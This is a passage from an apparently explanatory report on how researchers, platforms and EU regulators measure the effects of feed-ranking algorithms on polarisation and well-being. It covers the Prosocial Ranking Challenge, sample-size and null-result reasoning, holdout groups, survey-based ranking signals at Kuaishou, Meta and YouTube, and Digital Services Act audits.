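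About 74% of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience, so it is unlikely that many were trying to give the answers the researchers wanted. But the experiment was short and covered only X on computers.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms and tested three entries along with two rankers they chose themselves. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025.

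- **Uprank Bridging** moved posts and comments up if software detected qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also moved insults, threats and moral outrage down.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with posts that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected average supporters of both parties to find valuable.
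- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of what a person saw in a day.

The control group's posts went through the same server and came back in their original order. The server took half a second to respond to everyone, so a slower feed could not explain any difference between groups.

Attrition was heavy. About 255,000 people started the screening questionnaire and some 17,100 installed the extension, but only 9,386 both kept it for a week and completed the first survey. (The paper's group sizes add up to 9,709 because they include about 320 people who kept the extension but did not complete that survey.) The final survey in January had 3,739 responses, although the team had hoped for up to 12,000. Of the 9,386, 53% answered at least one of the two later surveys. Response rates in all five treatment groups were within about two percentage points of the control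 group's, which makes bias from dropouts less likely.

"Six months" also overstates how long participants had used the new feeds when they answered the January survey, which was about three or four months. The two Uprank rankers started on 6 September. The others started on X and Reddit in early October and on Facebook on 21 October.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024), in *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, registered ten main outcomes before the first rankers started:

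- mental health
- support for partisan violence
- beliefs about the other party's support for violence
- affective polarisation, meaning hostility between supporters of rival parties
- empathy with the other party
- political knowledge
- meaningful connection on the platforms
- experiences on the platforms
- negative emotions
- social media use.

The team later combined connection and experiences into one index based on the Neely questions. A software fault prevented them from calculating one of the two planned measures of use. They asked about negative emotions only in the short in-feed surveys, and the roughly 2,300 answers showed no significant effect.

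The table gives the main survey results in standard deviations. A negative number means less polarisation but worse experiences or well-being, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | People | Polarisation | Experiences (Neely) | Well-being |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | 1,312 | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | 1,400 | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 |
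| Challenging Stereotypes | 1,391 | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 |
| Diverse Approval | 1,433 | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Add News | 1,444 | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five, compared with 2,729 controls | 6,980 | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

Across the five rankers, polarisation fell slightly and people's experiences on the platforms got slightly worse. The evidence is stronger for the worse experiences, because their p-value of about 0.002 is below the 0.005 required by a strict correction for multiple tests with ten outcomes. The p-value for polarisation is about 0.02. Add News had the largest effect on both. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news is unpleasant to read, and that the posts it displaced may have mattered to people.

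Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day (about 11%), while time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook (about 7%) and 0.20 minutes on Reddit (about 11%). The researchers don't know why the platforms differed, but the increase on X shows that its own ranking did not maximize the time these people spent there.

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's announcement, compares this with the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi's experiment. But Piccardi's figure is for warmth towards the other party only, whereas part of the narrowing in the Challenge came from people feeling less warm towards their own.

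The researchers measured mental health with the five statements of the WHO-5, but offered five possible answers to each instead of the usual six, so the scores don't convert exactly to the standard scale. The estimated effect was −0.003 SD with a standard error of 0.019, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.040 to +0.034.

### How many people an experiment needs

The Challenge was large by academic standards, but too small to detect an effect on well-being as small as its effect on polarisation. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is:

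n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the true effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing it (80% power). For an effect of 0.03 SD, n is 15.7 / 0.0009, or about 17,400. With groups of that size, the standard error of the difference is 0.0107 SD, so an estimate has to exceed 0.021 SD to be significant, and about 80% of estimates will if the true effect is 0.03 SD.

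The last column below converts the effects to WHO-5 points, assuming a standard deviation of 20.

| True effect | People per group | WHO-5 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 SD | 170 | 6 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 2 |
| 0.06 SD | 4,360 | 1.2 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | 0.2 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Adjusting for a baseline survey that correlates at 0.7 with the final one cuts the required number from 17,400 to about 8,900. These numbers count completed surveys, so if only half of the participants answer the final survey, the researchers have to recruit twice as many.

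### What a null result rules out

"No significant effect" can mean that the effect is tiny or that the study could not measure it precisely. The confidence interval helps distinguish the two because it shows which effects are reasonably compatible with the data.

The Challenge's interval for well-being runs from −0.040 to +0.034 SD, or from a loss of about 0.8 WHO-5 points to a gain of 0.7. This is good evidence against an average benefit or harm as large as the 0.060 SD benefit from quitting Facebook, but poor evidence against an effect of 0.03 SD in either direction. With a standard error of 0.019, the experiment had only about a 35% chance of detecting a 0.03 SD effect, and 80% power would have required a true effect of about 0.053 SD.

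The intervals for Gauthier's results on X are also fairly wide. Calculated from the published p-values, they run from a loss of 0.10 SD in well-being to a gain of about 0.04 for switching the algorithm on, and from a loss of 0.05 to a gain of 0.03 for switching it off. These two experiments are the only ones on ranking described here that measured well-being beyond passing emotions, and neither can rule out a small effect.

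An interval also applies only to the change that people experienced. The Challenge's extension worked on computers but not on phones. It recorded an average of about 8.5 minutes a day of active use across the three platforms, while half of the participants said they spent over 90 minutes a day on social media. If changing those few minutes had no detectable effect, a company still can't conclude much about changing the feed on everyone's phone. That larger change could help more or do more harm.

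A null average can also hide gains and losses that cancel out.

### When a small average effect matters

An average loss of 0.03 SD could mean that everyone loses 0.6 WHO-5 points, which nobody would notice, or that 3% of people lose 20 points and the rest lose nothing. A company should care much more about the second case.

Small effects also matter more when they are easy to produce and last a long time. The Challenge's team points out that one-off exercises to reduce polarisation, such as watching an advert or talking to someone, have larger effects that wear off. A company can apply a new ranking to all its users and keep it running. The team also expects a real launch to have larger effects, because it would include phones and change what people share and what creators produce. These predictions are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. Creators might also learn to sound compassionate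 without becoming less hostile.

Small effects are easily confused with small biases. Suppose a new feed has no effect on well-being, but an extra 5% of its users stop answering surveys, and their average happiness is 0.6 SD below the group's. The average of those who remain rises by 0.05 × 0.6 / 0.95, or about 0.03 SD. A bigger sample would only narrow the confidence interval around this wrong answer. A company that wants to act on an effect of 0.03 SD should check for this bias first, and preferably repeat the experiment.

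Whether an effect of 0.03 SD is worth having also depends on what else gets worse. Add News reduced polarisation by 0.044 SD but worsened people's experiences by 0.068 SD. Measuring both effects in standard deviations doesn't mean that equal changes matter equally.

### When users affect one another

The usual analysis of an experiment assumes that one person's version of the feed doesn't affect anyone else. On social networks it often does, which statisticians call interference.

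Suppose a new feed makes people calmer, so that they write 8 hostile comments a month instead of 10. A company gives it to a random half of its users, and each user has as many friends with the new feed as with the old one. In both groups, users' friends therefore write an average of 9 hostile comments a month, so the two groups receive equally many. The company finds no effect on hostile comments received, although giving everyone the new feed would reduce them from 10 to 8.

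Interference can also exaggerate a benefit. For example, 100 people might all go to the same café and wait 20 minutes. An app then sends 10 of them to a similar café next door, where they wait 2 minutes, while the other 90 wait 18. In a comparison of the two groups, the recommendation appears to save 16 minutes. But if the app sends all 100 people next door, they wait 20 minutes again.

To reduce the problem, a company can randomly assign whole towns, schools or groups of friends, so that most of a person's contacts see the same version. This requires many more people, because users in the same town resemble one another. The required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of users in each town and ρ measures how similar they are. With 1,000 users per town and a ρ of 0.01, the factor is about 11, so each group needs about 191,000 people instead of 17,400. Some friendships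 cross town boundaries, so a little interference remains.

The problem is harder for effects on creators, because they respond to the ranking that most of their audience sees. When YouTube ranked by clicks, uploaders made misleading thumbnails because these were rewarded across the whole site. About 2,700 people used the two Uprank rankers, which favour compassionate posts through a browser extension, and that is too few to give a politician with a million followers a reason to write differently. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes the information available to everyone. The commentary doesn't measure this effect, but it explains why small changes in individual users' beliefs don't prove that an algorithm is harmless.

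Assigning towns doesn't solve this either, because most creators have audiences in many towns. A company could introduce a new ranking in one country with its own language, then compare how creators' posts change there and in other countries from before the introduction to after it. That would capture the creators' response, but one country is a very small sample. If an election starts there in the same month, the company can't separate its effect from the ranking's.

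### Long holdout groups

Most A/B tests end after a few weeks, and the company then gives everyone the winning version, which leaves it with no comparison group. To keep one, the company can use a long holdout group, a small random share of users who stay on an older or simpler version for months or years. It regularly gives the same surveys to this group and to the users on the current version.

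The measured size of an effect can depend greatly on how long an experiment runs. Jason Huang, David Reiley and Nickolai Riabov (2018) reported an experiment in which the music service Pandora varied the number of adverts it gave almost 35 million listeners for 21 months. The effect on how much people listened was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have suggested. Pandora varied adverts, not recommendations, but irritation with a feed could build up just as slowly.

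Holdouts can also reveal the total of many small effects. Suppose a video service makes 40 changes in a year, and each lowers well-being by 0.002 SD. To detect one such loss with 80% power, a test would need about 3.9 million completed surveys in each group, so each loss would probably go undetected. If the losses add up, users of the current version are 0.08 SD worse off than the holdout group by the end of the year. About 2,450 surveys in each group would be enough to detect this difference.

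The holdout doesn't show which of the 40 changes caused the harm. To narrow it down, the company can keep separate holdouts for different teams, as Instagram did when it withheld its community teams' recent changes from one group of users. If the group without changes to notifications is happier than other users and the group without changes to video ranking isn't, the company can look for the cause among the notification changes.

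The old version also gets worse with age. A ranking model trained on last year's videos has no information about this year's, so the current version may look better just because it is up to date. Engineers can retrain the old model on recent data, but most of that data comes from users of the new version. People also leave both groups over the years. The company should try to survey them too, because otherwise a feed that drives unhappy users away will again appear to make people happier.

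Keeping people on an old version can also be unfair to them. If early results show that a change protects teenagers from a serious harm, the company should extend the change to the holdout group at once, even though the company will then learn less about its long-term effects.

Interference affects holdouts too. A teenager in the holdout group still hears about the new feed's videos at school, and every video in the old feed comes from creators who have spent the year adapting to the new feed. If the new ranking has led them all to make angrier videos, both groups see them, and comparing the groups doesn't measure that part of the harm.

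## Acting on the results: release decisions and ranking by well-being signals

A company that measures how a change affects people can use the results to decide whether to release it. It can also train its ranking software to favour items that people say were good for them. Release decisions are difficult when the measures disagree, and a measure can become unreliable once software starts to maximise it.

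### When the measures disagree

Suppose Minnow, the invented video service, tests autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. It gives the feature to a random half of its users and compares them with the other half after four weeks.

| Measure | Change with autoplay | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Viewing time | +1% | +0.8% to +1.2% |
| Viewers who regret the time they spent the day before | +2 points (from 20% to 22%) | +1.1 to +2.9 points |
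| Well-being on the WHO-5, from 0 to 100 | 0 points | −1.5 to +1.5 points |

About 15,000 people in each half answered the question about regret, but only about 1,370 completed the WHO-5, which is why the WHO-5 interval is so wide.

Minnow could combine the three measures into one score. It might add 1 for each 1% of viewing time, subtract 0.4 for each point of regret and add 2 for each WHO-5 point. Autoplay then scores 1 − 0.8 + 0 = +0.2, and Minnow releases it. If Minnow subtracts 0.6 for each point of regret, the score is −0.2 and Minnow doesn't release it. To use a combined score, the staff must state how much regret they would accept in return for more viewing, and apply the same weights to every release. But the score doesn't show how uncertain they are about the effect on well-being. Given the WHO-5 interval alone, the first score could be anywhere from −2.8 to +3.2.

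Minnow could instead leave the measures in a table and ask a panel to decide. Everyone on the panel can see the wide interval, but the head of growth may think a 1% rise in viewing is worth some regret, and a researcher may disagree. The table doesn't show how to weigh viewing against regret, so the decision depends on who is on the panel and may be different next month.

The remaining rule is to pick one goal and use guardrail metrics to limit harm to other outcomes. Minnow's goal might be at least 0.5% more viewing time, with regret rising by no more than 1 point and the WHO-5 falling by no more than 1 point. Autoplay meets the goal, but the whole interval for the rise in regret is above the 1-point limit, so Minnow rejects it.

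If Minnow had allowed 3 points of regret, autoplay would have passed that test, and the release decision would have depended on well-being. The estimated change in well-being is zero, but the data are compatible with a loss of 1.5 points, so they don't rule out a breach of the well-being limit. In that case, Minnow should keep testing until it has about 8,400 completed WHO-5 surveys in each half, which would give a harmless feature a 90% chance of passing.

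Guardrails suit this case best because a combined score would let Minnow's gain from the extra viewing offset its users' regret. But each guardrail can block a good change by chance. If a harmless change has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent limits, it has only a 35% chance of passing them all. Minnow should therefore reserve guardrails for a few serious harms, and it can still use a combined score for smaller trade-offs, such as likes against comments.

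Small losses can also add up over many releases, so Minnow needs a second limit on the total difference between its current users and a long-term holdout group.

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe how companies already use different measures at different stages. Tests before a launch typically last one or two weeks. Teams also have goals for six to twelve months, which the company checks against a holdout group. Company-wide goals such as revenue and daily users are a level above these, and the predictions in the ranking formula are a level below. Well-being changes too slowly and varies too much for most two-week tests, so it fits better among the six-to-twelve-month goals. The typical measures the paper lists at each stage include clicks, daily users and content quality, but not well-being.

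### How survey answers get into the ranking

A company can't ask everyone about every video, so it asks a few people and predicts the other answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service. After someone has watched at least seven seconds or half of a video, the app may ask at the bottom of the screen whether they are satisfied with it. They can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of the people who see it respond, so a million views produce about 5,000 questions and fewer than 100 answers.

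The company then trains a model on these answers. The model learns how the answers relate to information the company has about every view, such as the video's topic and length and the viewer's history. It can then estimate how any user would answer about any video. Jonathan Stray points out in Hendrix's podcast *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (2024) that the same technology is used to predict clicks.

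Finally, the company adds the prediction to the ranking score. The table shows this for the three posts from the invented social network at the start, using made-up predictions of whether the user would call each post worth their time. Each new score is the old score plus 0.5 times the prediction.

| Post | Score from engagement | Predicted "worth my time" | New score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
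| A quarrel about parking | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| An article on local history | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

The photo now ranks above the quarrel, but with any weight below 0.4 the quarrel would have stayed on top. A company can truthfully say it ranks by survey answers while giving them so little weight that the ranking hardly changes.

Because survey answers are rare, a model that learns from clicks and surveys together will learn mostly from clicks. Li and colleagues reserve a small part of the model for survey answers and prevent the behavioural data from changing it. A further training step then pushes the main ranking towards the order this part produces.

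The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose viewers like half of all videos, and answer the survey 3% of the time when they like a video and 1% when they don't. Three-quarters of the answers will then be positive. Google researchers address this problem in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, which concerns a large system that already uses predicted satisfaction in its ranking.

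Even a good correction leaves the predictions rough. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they account for only about 4% of the variation. Predictions this weak can still improve the average recommended video when the software has thousands to choose from, but they are a poor guide to how one person will feel about one video.

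Li and colleagues tested their system on Kuaishou for seven days. In one of the two parts of the service they studied, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7%, while watch time rose by 0.6% and a measure of retention by 0.04%. They interpret the longer viewing as a sign of lasting value, but a week is too short to show that. They had also validated the survey question by confirming that satisfied viewers watched and liked more, so a question that revealed regret about long sessions might have failed the check.

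### Meta's interest survey and Retentive Relevance

In January 2026, Meta described a similar system for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. Each day, Meta asks a random sample of users to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. It weights the answers to correct for who responds, then trains a small model to predict the ratings from the main ranking system's predictions. It ranks videos with a high predicted match modestly higher and those with a low one lower.

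When Meta's earlier rules for guessing people's interests classed a video as a match, surveyed users agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention but gives no figure.

The better ratings are reassuring but expected, since Meta trained the model to predict answers to nearly the same question. Meta's other main evidence of success is engagement and retention. It doesn't report whether people felt better or regretted less of their viewing, and matching recommendations to their interests doesn't guarantee either outcome.

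Another group at Meta chose a survey question to predict whether people would come back. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked users how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and compared them with answers to two other questions, one about users' interests and one about whether a video was worth their time.

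They then tried to predict who would watch videos the next day. A model that used only behaviour and background data was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the question about returning raised this to 83.0%. Adding the question about interests gave 78.2%, and adding "worth your time" left it at 78.0%, neither of which was a significant improvement.

Bakhshi and colleagues consider this a strength of their question, and it is one for predicting retention. But it also means that people's views on whether a video was worth their time did not detectably help predict whether they would return. A company that chooses survey questions by how well they predict retention will discard the question about time well spent, which comes closer to measuring regret. Someone who opens an app compulsively and wishes they didn't can honestly answer "very likely" to the question about returning.

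The ranking formula leaves a video's score unchanged if the predicted chance of a positive answer is between 0.38 and 0.76, where the prediction is more uncertain. Above 0.76, the video gets a fixed bonus. Below 0.38, it loses points in proportion to the shortfall. With a penalty rate of 0.5, for example, a video with a predicted chance of 0.18 would lose 0.5 × (0.38 − 0.18) = 0.1.

Bakhshi and colleagues ran a 14-day experiment on a large social media platform:

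| Measure | Change | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169 | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36 | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 | ±1.3 |

The paper labels these changes as both percentages and percentage points. Sessions are a count, so a percentage makes more sense for them and would mean about three extra sessions for every 10,000. The fall in complaints is the best evidence that users had a better experience, because people who report a post or tap "not interested" are objecting to something they saw. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks of data don't show that users benefit in the longer run.

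### What companies have learned from their own tests

Most companies keep such results to themselves. Cunningham and colleagues drew on a day-long workshop with 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms, and then searched for public evidence for each point the group discussed. Much of what they found came from internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021. Several authors worked for Pinterest or LinkedIn, so they knew the subject well but also had some interest in showing that better ranking is good for business.

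| Finding | Public evidence | Unpublished company reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking by engagement keeps people on a platform | Experiments at Facebook, Instagram and Twitter on time spent or posts viewed | Long experiments that also found higher retention |
| Quality signals increase use in the long run | A two-year Facebook test and a three-month YouTube test | Participants' belief that many kinds of signal do this |
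| Ranking by survey answers helps retention | None that was clear in 2024 | Survey predictions that correlated with long-term retention on several platforms |
| Ranking changes rarely have a measurable effect on general well-being | Facebook and Instagram studies | Similar experience at other companies |

The evidence that engagement ranking increases use is strong. In the 2020 election experiments, switching to a time-ordered feed cut time spent by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter users whom the company had kept on a time-ordered feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These figures measure use, but retention depends on people choosing to come back, and the evidence for that claim comes mainly from experiments that the companies haven't published. Departing from a platform's own ranking also doesn't always reduce use. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's feeds increased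 time spent on X, though they reduced it on Facebook and Reddit.

In the most informative test of quality signals, Facebook removed many of them from some users' feeds. These signals had lowered the ranking of items such as clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts. After a month, the users without them were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. A company that relied on the one-month result would have removed the signals from everyone's feed and lost users slowly, without knowing why. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta and helped write the paper, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse figures now for a benefit that takes two years to appear.

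Not every improvement helps a platform keep its users. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* distinguishes low-quality content, which eventually drives people away, from "sensitive" content such as nudity, hate speech and partisan attacks, which usually brings them back. Platforms that hoped surveys would justify removing sensitive content have often found that users feel fairly positive about it. Milli and colleagues similarly found that sorting tweets by what people said they wanted mostly removed hostile posts from the other political side. A company that wants less hate speech may have to accept, or at least plan for, a loss of users.

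Ranking by predicted survey answers can still affect more than engagement. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using predicted survey answers of some kind. The practice may be less common elsewhere, since the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls it "far from pervasive". The Kuaishou and Meta papers have since added public evidence that it can increase retention, though only over one or two weeks.

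Workshop participants had much less success improving general well-being. They found that companies can reduce a specific bad experience, such as unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but that broad measures of well-being hardly change. Instagram, for example, found that hiding the number of likes cut reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on well-being measures. Cunningham and colleagues warn against concluding that platforms have no effect on well-being, because experiments on individual users do not measure how publishers respond to a new ranking.

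### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook changed its ranking to pursue its 2018 goal of more "meaningful social interactions", which it presented as good for well-being and measured with a panel survey. The software couldn't directly detect whether an interaction was meaningful, so it predicted which posts people would want to discuss with their friends.

In practice this meant giving a lot of weight to comments and shares. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021 that Facebook's internal points system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a simple reshare and 30 for a substantial comment. People write long comments to insult strangers as well as to comfort friends.

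At first Facebook appeared to be giving up engagement for its users' benefit. Stray quotes Zuckerberg telling investors that changes to video recommendations in late 2017, also meant to benefit users, had cut time on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. But leaked documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues show little benefit to users. In one 2018 test, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people that year found no difference in general well-being between users who had the recent changes and a holdout group that had gone without them for six months. If the two groups were the same size, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.018 standard deviations, so a large average benefit is very unlikely.

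According to Hagey and Horwitz, political parties in Europe told Facebook that the new ranking had pushed them towards harsher attacks. One Polish party's social media team estimated that negative posts had grown from 50% to 80% of its output. Parties have an obvious reason to blame an algorithm for their own conduct, but Iyer also recalls publishers telling Meta that its incentives led them to publish things they weren't proud of. By 2021, Facebook had stopped promoting political posts based on predicted comments or shares.

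### "Bad for the world"

Facebook also asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. In 2020 its analysts found that the posts with the highest reach were more likely than average to be rated "bad" and less likely to be rated "good".

Kevin Roose, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel reported in the *New York Times* that November that Facebook engineers had acted on the answers by training a model to predict which posts users would consider bad for the world, and moving those posts down. People saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. The company then tried and approved a weaker version, which left more of the objectionable posts in place but did not reduce visits.

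Facebook was in effect using visits as a guardrail and allowed almost no loss. If it had set a limit on harmful posts and tried to keep as many visits as possible within that limit, it could have chosen the stronger version based on the same two tests. So which measure a company treats as the goal and which as the guardrail can matter as much as what it measures.

The wording of the question is also somewhat suspect. Cunningham and colleagues report a claim by former employees that Facebook chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the wording suited a company that wanted to remove such posts without seeming to judge them itself, but the survey is weaker as independent evidence that the posts were harmful.

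### YouTube and Pinterest

YouTube's engineers originally assumed that longer viewing meant happier viewers. Cristos Goodrow, who led the work on recommendations, recalled that they made about 150 changes in 2016 to reach a goal of a billion hours watched a day, and that some of these raised watch time by as little as 0.2%. In 2015 the company began asking viewers whether they were satisfied with particular videos, because it had learned that people could watch longer without having a good experience. It then added predictions of viewers' answers to its ranking.

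One version of the survey offered five answers, four of them positive: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Several workshop participants said that people nearly always choose 4 or 5 on an ordinary five-point scale, so a company needs several positive options to tell a decent video from an excellent one.

Stray found no published figures on how much satisfaction rose, or on whether viewers' lives improved in other ways. YouTube's surveys are a better guide than watch time alone, but outsiders can't tell how much better.

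Pinterest has argued most openly for signals other than engagement. Its chief executive, Bill Ready, compares engagement ranking to a car crash that people can't look away from, though hardly anyone would ask to see another. The company produced a *Field Guide to Non-Engagement Signals* with the University of California, Berkeley, and the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have worked on platform safety. The guide recommends quality scores and surveys about individual items. According to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*, it also includes advice on tuning a feed for emotional well-being. Social Media Today notes that a platform gets fewer clicks as soon as it removes clickbait, and that investors may see only that drop.

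Pinterest's best-known decision, turning off social features for users under 16 in 2023, had little to do with ranking. Fortune (2025) reports that this caused the share price to fall by 26%, but that Generation Z later grew to more than 40% of its users. This suggests that a company can protect teenagers and still attract young people. It doesn't show that the teenagers were better off, because Fortune again measures success by the number of users.

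### Goodhart's law and ways to limit it

Goodhart's law, that a measure loses its meaning once it becomes a target, applies to ranking partly for a simple statistical reason. Suppose predicted survey answers have a correlation of 0.2 with real answers, and real answers have a correlation of 0.3 with how people feel about their viewing a month later. If the prediction is related to those later feelings only through the real answers, its correlation with them is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Software that picks videos two standard deviations above average on the prediction then gains only about 0.12 standard deviations on the outcome that matters, because most of what it has selected is error.

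The relationship between a signal and well-being can also change once people respond to the ranking. If creators learn that Minnow ranks by "Was this video worth your time?", they may end their videos with an inspiring message just before the question appears, which would improve the answers but not the videos. If the parties' account is right, something similar happened on Facebook, where comments were a sign of friendship until campaign teams began producing them by starting fights.

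One defence is to keep some measures out of training. Minnow could train its ranking on "worth your time" and use next-day regret only to check the results. If "yes" answers rise from 60% to 66% while regret rises from 20% to 23%, the ranking is probably favouring videos that people approve of in the moment and regret later. Facebook did something similar in 2022, when it ranked posts partly by the predicted chance that a user would dismiss them with the X in the corner. It judged the result by separate survey questions, and "worth your time" ratings improved by 3.3%.

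A measure can become a target even if no model trains on it, because managers use it to choose which changes to release. Suppose Minnow tests 100 changes that have no effect on satisfaction, and each test has a standard error of 0.1 points. About 50 will look beneficial by chance, with an average apparent gain of 0.08 points. If Minnow releases those 50 and adds up the gains, it will report an improvement of 4 points that doesn't exist. A comparison with a long-term holdout group would show no improvement, as long as Minnow hadn't used the same group to choose the changes.

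Companies can also rotate the questions they train on while keeping the outcome questions the same. A creator who has learned to make videos that viewers rate as "worth your time" may do worse when viewers are asked whether they would recommend the video to a friend. At Kuaishou's response rate, however, a new question needs at least a billion views to collect 100,000 answers. Rotation also doesn't fix a weakness that all the questions share. If they all appear right after a video, the answers won't reflect regret felt the next morning.

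The most important defence is to re-check the proxy against the outcome. Minnow could randomly assign users to three versions of its feed that give predicted survey answers no weight, some weight or a lot, and track their sleep and well-being for six months. Random assignment is needed because contented people may both rate videos highly and sleep well, whatever the feed shows them. If a higher weight improves the ratings but reduces teenagers' sleep, Minnow should lower the weight or limit late-night recommendations. Facebook's survey of 100,000 people was a check of this kind, and it found no difference in well-being. The company could still have defended comments between friends as worth having, but it no longer had grounds to use them as a measure of well-being.

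## How regulators and outside researchers check a platform

Outsiders learned mainly from documents leaked by an employee that Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" ranking did little for well-being. Regulators in several countries now want companies to produce such evidence routinely, and they can demand risk assessments, audits and internal data. Researchers without those powers set up test accounts, collect data from volunteers or run their own surveys.

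### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online platforms. Its strictest rules cover services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. Five of the duties it places on these companies bear on well-being:

1. At least once a year, and before launching a feature that could greatly affect the risks, the company assesses how its design could harm people. The assessment must cover its recommender system and serious harm to physical and mental well-being.
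2. It takes reasonable and effective steps to reduce the risks it finds.
3. It pays an independent auditor to check every year whether it has complied.
4. It offers a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning personal data from which software predicts someone's interests or behaviour.
5. It gives data to researchers who are studying these risks and have a national regulator's approval.

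Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, a law firm's commentary, notes that two of the law's four categories of risk concern behavioural addiction.

The duty to assess features before launch has already led TikTok to withdraw one. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people with points for watching videos. The European Commission, which enforces these rules against the largest platforms, opened a case because TikTok had not first assessed the risk of addiction. TikTok withdrew the rewards from the EU that August and promised not to bring them back.

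Approved researchers have been able to request companies' internal data only since October 2025. The European Commission's rules give A/B test results as an example of such data, so a researcher could ask what happened when a company changed its ranking. But the results will cover only what the company measured, which may be just watch time. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

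### What companies and auditors have published

The first risk assessments date from 2023, but companies didn't have to publish them until after their first audits, in late 2024. In a typical assessment, the company rates how likely and how severe each risk is, then rates it again after taking its safeguards into account. These ratings are the company's own judgements, so it may lower a risk from "high" to "medium" because fewer teenagers lost sleep, or because staff expected bedtime reminders to work.

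A coalition of civil-society groups complained in March 2025 that the first reports focused on harmful posts, neglected risks from the design of the services, and gave little data on whether safeguards worked. Critics also object that each company defines and scores risks in its own way. The law doesn't define well-being or set a way to measure it, so one company may rate a risk "low" that another would rate "medium".

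Two Facebook estimates show how much a definition can matter. Justin Cheng, Moira Burke and Elena Goetz Davis (2019), who worked for the company, estimated that at most 3.1% of its American users had "problematic use", which they defined as both harm to their lives and a feeling of lost control. In 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported internal surveys in which about 12.5% of users described compulsive use that affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. The surveys differed in other ways too, but by choosing the lower figure, a company could make the problem look about a quarter as large.

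Auditors check whether a company has met its legal duties, so their audits don't establish how its platform affects people. An auditor might confirm that Minnow, the invented video service, has carefully assessed the risk to teenagers' sleep, even if nobody has measured how long they sleep. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. In the first round of audits, some auditors declined to reach conclusions on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so their audits left out some of the most disputed questions.

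### The cases on addictive design

In 2026 the Commission issued three preliminary findings that give more detail on what the assessments left out. In February it preliminarily found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026).

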